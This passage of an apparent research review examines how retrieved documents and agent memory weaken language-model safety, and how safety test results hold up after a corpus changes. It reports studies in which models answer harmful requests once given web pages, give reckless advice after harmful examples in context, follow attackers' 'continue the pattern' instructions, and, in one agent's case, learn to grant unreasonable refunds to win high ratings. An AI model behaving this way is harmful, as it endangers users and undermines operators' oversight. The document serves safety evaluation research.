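Three safety classifiers each judged whether a response was harmful, and the majority verdict decided the label. All five models were most harmful when the documents contained the answer and least harmful with random articles. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so, while Phi was slightly more harmful and Qwen was clearly more harmful.

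Random articles gave the safest behavior largely because of the instructions. The prompt told the model to use only its own knowledge when there were no documents, and only the documents in the other three conditions. A model given articles about birds and gardens can truthfully reply that they don't contain the answer. Refusals for this reason became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser rightly count them separately from refusals for safety reasons, because a model that refuses for lack of information may comply once a search finds some.

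They also conclude that a long context isn't enough to make a model unsafe. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the instructions changed along with the documents. The random articles may also have been shorter. In the one example they print, the random articles total about 8,000 characters and the on-topic ones about 34,000.

Leaving out the condition with no documents gives a fairer comparison, since the other three share the same instructions. Replacing random articles with on-topic ones raised the share of responses with the harmful content by 4 to 18 points, depending on the model. Replacing the on-topic articles with one that contained the answer raised it by another 28 to 72 points.

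### Pages that warn against the act

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) describes AgentREVEAL, a framework for testing agents that read web pages. Nawal and colleagues varied both the pages and how the model received them. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, and rated each page for its relevance to the request and its stance, from opposing the act to enabling it. GPT-4o scored the responses of eight open models from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives averages over the models.

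| What the model read | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| On-topic page that opposes the act | 2.25 |
| On-topic page in the middle of the stance scale | 2.71 |
| On-topic page that enables the act | 2.91 |

Even pages with warnings or counterarguments made responses more harmful than no page at all, raising the average score from 1.80 to 2.25 on a five-point scale. Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% rise in harmful compliance, but the 25% is the rise in the average score, not in the share of requests that the models complied with. The percentage also depends on where the scale begins. Measured from full refusal, which scores 1, the average rose from 0.80 to 1.25, or 56%. It is clearer to call it an increase of 0.45 points. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the opposing pages, but the difference was statistically reliable for only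 five.

The off-topic pages covered harmful subjects (malware, a software flaw and an illegal drug), but they had little effect on requests about other subjects. This suggests that a page has to match the request to weaken a refusal.

The same pages also did more harm when the model fetched them in response to the harmful request. The mean score was 2.66 in that case, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it saw the request. The researchers think a model that has begun to act on a request is less likely to refuse it. To check whether the extra turn alone explained the drop from 2.66 to 2.44, they added a harmless exchange before the usual prompt in a related test on six models. This produced only about a third of the reduction.

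They summarize the results in a formula for on-topic pages:

rise in harmfulness = α + β·B + γ·s

B is 1 if the model fetches the page in the same turn as the harmful request, and 0 otherwise. The stance s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one. From the averages, β is 0.22 and γ is 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An enabling page fetched in the same turn raises the score by 1.11. Subtracting β and γ leaves about 0.23 for α, the effect of an on-topic page whatever its stance.

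These figures are a rough guide. Delivery and topic interact, since the gap between fetching in the same turn and fetching earlier fell from 0.22 to 0.12 when the pages were off topic, but the formula has no interaction term. The opposing and enabling pages were also different web pages, so they may have differed in length or authority as well as stance.

### Content, topic or presence?

The experiments with irrelevant documents suggest that the mere presence of retrieved text does not make a model unsafe. In AgentREVEAL, the average score was about the same with off-topic pages as with no page, and in RAG-Safety-Bench, rates of harm were lowest with random articles. Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because their agents searched for material related to the request, so even one document would usually have been on topic.

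The effect of topic is less clear when the documents don't contain the answer. An and colleagues found a large increase for Llama 3 8B with safe documents, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found none for the similar Llama 3.1 8B with on-topic articles. Their different screening rules may explain this. An and colleagues called a paragraph safe unless both judges flagged it, so some of their safe documents may have contained part of a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if a judge found that the on-topic articles didn't even partly answer it. The studies also used different questions and classifiers, and nobody has tested both sets of documents on the same model.

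I think that content has the largest effect when a document contains the harmful answer, and that topic has a smaller effect that varies by model. Instructions and delivery can strengthen or weaken both effects.

### Supplying harmful content and releasing it

If a page that only warns against an act makes a model explain how to do it, the explanation has to come from somewhere other than the page. Nawal and colleagues looked for its source in two Qwen models, using 100 requests for each. Adding a page opposing the act raised the harmfulness score for 26 requests on the 7B model and 28 on the 14B model. In those cases, the pages scored about 2 on the same scale, while the responses scored above 4. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the responses didn't appear on the page.

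The researchers also had each model answer with its refusals removed and no page in the context, to see what its weights contained. They compared this unrestricted answer with the one written with the page in cases where both were harmful. The answer written with the page overlapped more in wording with the unrestricted answer than with the page itself in 11 of 14 cases on the 7B model and 10 of 11 on the 14B model.

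This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the weights supplied the content. New wording can be a paraphrase, and two answers to the same request tend to resemble each other more than either resembles a web page. The individual cases are more persuasive because some responses contain details that the page doesn't mention in any form.

A document can therefore affect a harmful answer in two ways. It *supplies* the content when the model takes the content from the document. It *releases* the content when the model could already produce it from its weights but would have refused without the document.

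Let a be a page that contains the harmful answer, t an on-topic page that doesn't, and w the same content in the weights. Suppose the model refuses when it has no documents, but complies with either page. The provenance polynomial is then

a + w·t

The weights w can produce the date of the Eiffel Tower on their own, but they aren't enough here, because the model refuses without the retrieved page t. If t is the only page in the context, removing it restores the refusal, so leave-one-out gives t full credit for an answer it doesn't contain. But w is just as necessary, because a model that had never learned the content couldn't give the answer even with t in its context. Neither is responsible alone, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

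The museum's brochure supports the answer 1889, but removing it doesn't change the answer. A page that releases harmful content from the model's weights is the reverse case, because it changes the answer without supporting it. A check for support would therefore miss that page. A method that removes documents would find it, but could give the impression that the harmful content was on the page.

An ordinary closed-book run doesn't help much in telling whether a harmful answer came from the model's weights or its retrieved context, because the model may know the answer and refuse to give it. Nawal and colleagues therefore had to remove the refusals first.

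The big jump in RAG-Safety-Bench suggests that when the page contains the harmful answer, the page usually supplied it. In a single case, though, the weights may hold the same content, and the page may also have prompted the model to produce it from there. One could separate the two sources by changing a detail on the page, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, and checking which version appears in the response. None of these experiments did that.

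For release, Nawal and colleagues also gathered some direct evidence of the page's effect by measuring the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal.

| What the model read | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same page without its terms for the harmful subject | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated article | 0.77 | 0.79 |

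The rewritten page kept its warnings, so the words about the subject seem to have caused most of the increase in harm. However, the researchers chose cases in which the opposing page had already made the response more harmful, so almost any other text would look safer by comparison. They also report 50 such cases per model, but found only 26 and 28 in the pool they drew from.

If a retrieved page supplies harmful content, an operator may only need to remove the page. But if the page only prompts the model to produce harmful content from its weights, a filter that looks for harmful pages has little to find. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of the opposing pages and only 39% of the enabling ones. *COMPASS* (2026), which presents a method for training safer search agents, reports that agents whose documents were filtered still gave harmful answers 33.8%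 of the time on average, compared with 16.3% for agents trained with its method. As with the repairs to ChatGPT and Grok, a successful fix to the weights doesn't show that the weights were the only source of the problem.

### Judges, small models and frontier models

All of these rates depend on a model that classifies responses as harmful or not. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared their three classifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappa with each of them was below 0.5. Overall, the classifiers flagged 14% to 20% of responses. For financial crimes, ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% and WildGuard 23%, partly because none of ShieldGemma's four policies is about fraud.

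The three classifiers mostly showed the same pattern across the four sets of documents, so comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single rate. A classifier could still distort a comparison if the documents change the style of the answers. The classifiers missed some harmful responses because the model described the content as educational, and a model may do this more often when summarizing an article.

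Most of the models were also small. Larger models seem to have the same problem, but less severely. Yu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B's refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 82% alone to 24% with Wikipedia, while the 27B version's fell from 91% to 70%. In AgentREVEAL, opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-14B's score by 0.97 points but the 32B version's by only 0.18, too little to rule out chance.

Results for commercial models are mixed. In An and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled when it was given safe documents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed below 1%. Yu and colleagues report that a model without tools refused 97% of one set of harmful prompts, while Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, refused 79%. But Operator is a complete product, and they don't establish that it ran on the same weights as the model without tools.

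Nawal and colleagues tested opposing pages on six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Harmfulness rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, where the pages often made refusals much more likely because, the researchers explain, they usually discuss copyright enforcement and not the requested work. The average for the open models includes those requests, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable.

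These commercial models are all old now. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test any commercial models, because sending their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and they ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark instead. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models with and without web search and found that search didn't consistently make responses more reliable, fair or safe. But their questions came from ordinary users looking for information. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in safety on harmless prompts, even for a small model whose refusals of harmful prompts dropped sharply, so good results on everyday questions would be weak evidence of how a current model handles harmful requests once it can search.

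## Whether a safety assessment holds after the corpus changes

Suppose the museum tests its assistant with the documents connected, so the result describes the system that visitors use. A month later the staff add an exhibition guide and withdraw an old one. The weights and the system prompt haven't changed, but the assistant now reads different text. This is a *corpus shift*, and the staff want to know how much of the test result still holds.

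### How far the failure rate can rise

A system's failure rate is an average over the questions people ask and the contexts retrieved for them:

F = Σ p(x) × f(x, c(x))

Here p(x) is the share of questions that are x, c(x) is the context the system retrieves for x, and f(x, c) is the probability that the model fails when given x and c. A failure can be a harmful answer, a wrong answer or anything else the museum tests for.

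If only the corpus changes, p and f stay the same. The change in the failure rate is then

F_new − F_old = Σ p(x) × [f(x, c_new(x)) − f(x, c_old(x))]

The bracket is 0 for every question whose context is the same as before, and it can't exceed 1 for the others. So

F_new ≤ F_old + s

where s is the share of questions whose context changed.

The lower an assistant's measured failure rate, the more a small change to the corpus can raise it in relative terms. Suppose the assistant failed on 20 of 10,000 questions, or 0.2%, and the new corpus changes the context for 300 of those questions, or 3%. If the assistant now fails on all 300, and the 20 old failures were among the other questions, it fails on 320 in total, or 3.2%, which is sixteen times the original rate. If the measured rate had been 20%, the same change could have raised it only to 23%.

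This is a worst case, and most new documents are harmless. But failure rates on the affected questions can be very high, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser found when an article contained the answer to a harmful question.

In the default arrangement, where software searches with the user's question, the museum can find s without running the model. It runs the search on both versions of the corpus and counts the questions that get different passages. The share of documents that changed is a poor substitute for s because it ignores how many questions each document affects. One new page about parking can change the results for every question about parking, but even a thousand new pages have no effect if nobody asks about their subject. For an agent that writes its own searches, s is the share of runs that would get a changed search result at any step, and measuring it requires running the model.

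The bound also assumes that people keep asking the same questions. A new exhibition will bring new questions, which the old test did not cover.

### Tests with no failures

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence and call it the *rule of three*. If the museum sees no failures in 1,500 tests, the true rate could still be 0.2%, and the corpus shift above could raise it to 3.2%.

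The museum can do much better by testing only what changed. Suppose it samples 300 of the questions whose contexts are new and finds no failures. By the rule of three, at most 1% of those questions fail, so the new overall rate is at most

0.2% + 3% × 1% = 0.23%

Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. A sample of 300 questions from all visitors would include only about nine with a changed context, which is too few to learn much about such questions.

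### C-RAG

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known statistical guarantee for retrieval systems. It measures a system's average risk on N examples and computes an upper limit on the risk that holds with a chosen confidence. The risk can be any score from 0 to 1, and the paper uses one minus ROUGE-L, where ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text.

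Let a be the measured risk and ε the accepted chance of being wrong. One version of their limit is the value b above a for which

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/ε)/N

They compute a second limit from the binomial distribution and use the smaller of the two. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − b)ᴺ = ε, which is the rule of three again. With 3 failures in 1,500 tests, a measured rate of 0.2%, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.6%. (The paper words its guarantee as if it covered each single answer, but the result it adapts is about the average, and a limit of 0.6% would make no sense for one answer that either fails or doesn't.)

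This requires the later questions to come from the same distribution as the test questions. Kang and colleagues then extend the guarantee to shifted distributions, provided that the shift is no larger than a known *Hellinger distance* ρ. The distance between distributions P and Q is

H = √(1 − Σ √(P(z)Q(z)))

It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If R is the average risk before the shift and V is its variance, the limit for a very large test is

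R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × √V

The theorem covers shifts in the questions and reference answers while the knowledge base stays the same. To apply it to a corpus shift, we have to count the retrieved context as part of each example. If 3% of the museum's contexts are replaced by new text, the sum in the distance is 0.97, which makes ρ about 0.17. With R = 0.2%, the formula gives 8.2%, compared with 3.2% from the elementary bound. For a test of 1,500 questions, the full formula adds about 11 percentage points for sampling error.

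The elementary bound is lower because it uses the fact that 97% of the contexts are the same. The Hellinger distance also allows for other changes of the same size, such as visitors asking more of the questions that already fail. C-RAG's guarantee is therefore more useful when nobody knows which questions have shifted, though somebody still has to supply ρ.

Kang and colleagues created shifts by changing how much each test example counted, without altering the knowledge base of over 6 million documents. The limits held, and they remained informative up to a distance of 0.2, which corresponds to replacing 4% of the contexts.

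They also prove that, with high probability, retrieval lowers the guaranteed risk compared with the model alone. This need not contradict the experiments in which safe documents made models less safe, because the proof concerns a one-layer model with a better-than-random retriever and a large enough knowledge base, and their own experiments measured risk as distance from a reference text. A detailed answer to a harmful request could score very well on that measure.

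### Later guarantees

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to agents. The method scores the risk of every step in a run, including retrieval and tool calls, and stops the run if the combined score is too high. It sets the threshold from past runs that have been checked for failures. In one test built from a public question-answering dataset, the researchers made retrieval harder after setting the threshold. A version that scored only the final answer then let through failures at a rate of 31.7%, against a target of 8%. Scoring the whole run cut this rate to about zero, but the method intervened in 69% of runs.

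When the corpus drifts, their guaranteed limit on risk becomes the target plus L × W, where W is the distance between the old and new runs and L is how fast risk can change with distance. Both L and W have to be estimated. In the researchers' own audit, the typical margin after a shift, including sampling error, was 0.675, while the actual failure rate was 0.003. Adding that margin to the target gives a limit of about 0.76, which is too high to be useful as a guarantee. They recommend treating the margin as a warning score instead. They say that after the distribution drifts, no method can certify the same risk without some assumption that connects the old data to the new.

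Another approach is to adjust the threshold as results come in. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on data divided by date or source. The fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 setups, and the adaptive one missed in only 1. When the researchers set the threshold on one dataset and moved to another, both missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The average risk on the new datasets was 0.40 to 0.84, compared with a target of 0.10, so the system could meet the target only by withholding nearly everything. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that a distribution shift requires recalibration.

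### Harmful text as evidence and as an example

All these limits treat a changed context as a possible failure, regardless of how it might cause one. A document with a wrong date can cause wrong answers about that date. Some text in the context can also change how a model behaves on subjects the text never mentions.

Researchers first saw *emergent misalignment* in training, when models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior started to behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples in the context could have the same effect with no change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then asked whether the harmful text alone was enough to cause it.

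In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro received eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by a question from a set of 64, mostly about other topics. The same advice appeared, word for word, either as an assistant's earlier answers, with an open slot for the next answer, or as documents to consult. A judge model rated less than 1% of the answers misaligned when the advice appeared as documents. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier answers. In that condition, the model responded to a question about loneliness after a move abroad by recommending that the person cut off their existing social support.

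The next experiment kept the text in document form and varied whether the advice was harmful and whether the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on questions unrelated to the advice.

| Advice in the documents | No instruction to continue | Told to continue the style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, finance | 0.0% | 54.3% |
| Safe, finance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
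| Harmful, sports | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Safe, sports | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly the whole effect is an interaction, so testing either change separately would have missed it.

The effect also depends on the model. The text affected Grok 4.1 when it appeared as the model's own earlier answers, but barely did when it appeared as tool results. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between examples and documents.

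With real retrieval, unsafe answers increased mostly on questions related to the documents' subject. Liu and colleagues built a corpus that was half harmful advice and half safe advice. On related questions, unsafe answers rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports when the prompt asked the model to continue the documents' style. On the broad set of questions, unsafe answers for finance rose from 0% to 4.5%, an increase too small to rule out chance. In another test, attackers' instructions to continue the pattern worked 40% to 56% of the time. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced this to 0 in 105 attempts in every case.

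For some models, a safety result depends on the role the system gives its documents as well as on their content. Adding ordinary reference pages to the corpus is unlikely to invalidate the result, but adding old chat logs, as an operator might well do, seems much riskier.

### Agents that write their own corpus

An agent with a memory stores notes from earlier tasks and retrieves them later. Its corpus changes with every task, without anyone deciding that it should. After a few weeks, nearly every context may contain something new. The share s is then close to 1, and the elementary bound allows any failure rate.

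Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarized what it had learned. Before the repairs, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

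The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, researchers asked the agent 10 test questions after every 10 rounds. Safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. In the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and had apparently learned that refunds please customers. This is one simulation with a small test, but it illustrates why a good result at round 50 may be weak evidence about safety at round 60.

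The effect is hard to measure over time because the agent's inputs can change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company's collapse. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over the months, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

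The researchers therefore saved the agent's memory at several points and ran the same 40 test questions on each copy, without letting the agent store anything from the tests. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. In simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for several memory designs that search widely through old notes. It stayed around 10% to 20% for a design that keeps only recent notes. Shuffling the stored interactions didn't remove the upward trend, so their content matters more than their order.

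The researchers chose questions on which at least one design had already failed, so those rates are not estimates for everyday use. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure counts violations that memory causes but doesn't subtract any that memory prevents.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a related problem in all eight models they tested. A stored preference, such as a concern with saving money, made the models choose worse tool settings in tasks where the preference didn't apply. They did this 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which deliberately adds misleading memories, also reports a substantial loss of safety and finds that fixed warnings in the prompt are not enough.

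### Finding the results that are out of date

A record of sources can reduce the amount of retesting. Suppose that the museum saves, for each of 1,000 test questions, the five passages in the context. It then withdraws the old exhibition guide, which appears in 12 of the records. Those 12 results are out of date, and the other 988 still stand, because deleting a passage that wasn't in the top five doesn't change the top five. (Some search software scores each passage partly by how rare its words are in the whole corpus, so a large deletion can reorder the others.)

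The museum has to run the 12 questions again, because the search will return another passage in place of the missing one, and no one knows yet how the model will respond to it. In a database, the provenance polynomials would give the new answers without a rerun.

A new document is harder to handle because it isn't in any record. If the museum also saved the fifth passage's score for each question, it could compare the new document's score with that one to see whether the document would enter the context. This would show which tests to repeat, but not which of them will fail. It would also miss questions that nobody thought to test until the new document made them possible.

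Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts violations from the question and the retrieved text, before the model answers. It caught 97% and 98% of the memory-induced violations in the two simulated offices, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. A monitor like this could help testers decide which changed contexts to test first, but it would also need testing on new documents because it was trained on old ones.

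None of this works unless the museum can recover what its assistant retrieved. People who cite databases call this the problem of *fixity*, meaning that a citation should lead to the data as it was when it was cited, even if the data has since been updated. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) explains that a language model often uses the results of querying a source that changes, so a proper citation may need to identify both the query and the version of the source. He notes that fixity is still a problem for ordinary databases, but thinks data retrieved at the time of an answer is the easiest to start with, because the sources are available then.

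Silvello is mainly concerned with credit for the people who create data, but the same record would also be useful for a safety test. In a *versioned corpus*, every update creates a numbered version, and the old versions remain available. The museum could then record which versions of the corpus, search software, system prompt and model produced each test result. If the failure rate rises, the museum could run the old and new versions side by side. An assistant that searches the open web has no such versions, so its operator would have to save the pages.

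### What the EU's code requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter covers models, not AI systems, but under it, developers should take into account, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated (Future of Life Institute online edition).

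Developers who sign the code commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and again under certain later conditions. In between, they run lighter tests at "trigger points". The chapter's examples include elapsed time, computing power, user access and affordances. Affordances would naturally cover a new search tool, but none of the examples is a change in the documents that the tool searches. Developers also need not repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but it is hard to judge whether an assessment is still appropriate without knowing how much of a system's context has changed.

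The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' practices, summarizes an appendix to the code under which tests should match how people are expected to use the model. The listed measures include adapting the model's tools and the software around it, which supports testing with search turned on. The comparison also mentions cybersecurity tests with flexible token limits, but those change how long a model can work, not what it reads.

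A developer can't test every corpus its customers will connect. The museum can test its own, but this chapter's recommendations are for developers.

### What a test of the weights still predicts

Testing a model without documents is still useful, because some models seem to resist bad contexts better than others. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests of agents that work with a user's files and passwords, violations rose most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 as memory grew, on both platforms, and least for Claude Opus 4.6. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was consistently the safest of seven models when past experience favored a harmful shortcut.

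A safety ranking of models tested without documents can also hold when they are given documents. For six of the models in An and colleagues' experiment, the rates of unsafe answers with no documents and with safe documents had a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 means the same order. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which tied for safest without documents and came fourth with them. An operator who chose a model by the test without documents would usually have chosen well, but could have picked Llama 3 8B.

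A safety test can't rank models that all pass it. All seven models that Shao and colleagues tested had an unsafe rate of zero without memory, but several exceeded 60% with it. The test without memory couldn't have predicted which model would be safest with memory.

The ranking of models can also depend on the kind of context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after various tasks. When another model argued with them using factual information, GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position 27.2% of the time. After long readings, Claude Sonnet 4 changed more often than GPT-5, 18.4% against 13.5%. The arguments concerned moral and safety questions and the readings concerned politics, so the difference in subject may explain part of the reversal.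 The software around a model matters as well. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's violation rate leveled off at 10% on one agent platform and reached 30% on another.

If a model can't produce some harmful content even with its refusals removed, that result should hold however the corpus changes, because no retrieved document can make the model produce the content from its weights. A document could still supply the content, so the operator would have to check the corpus separately.
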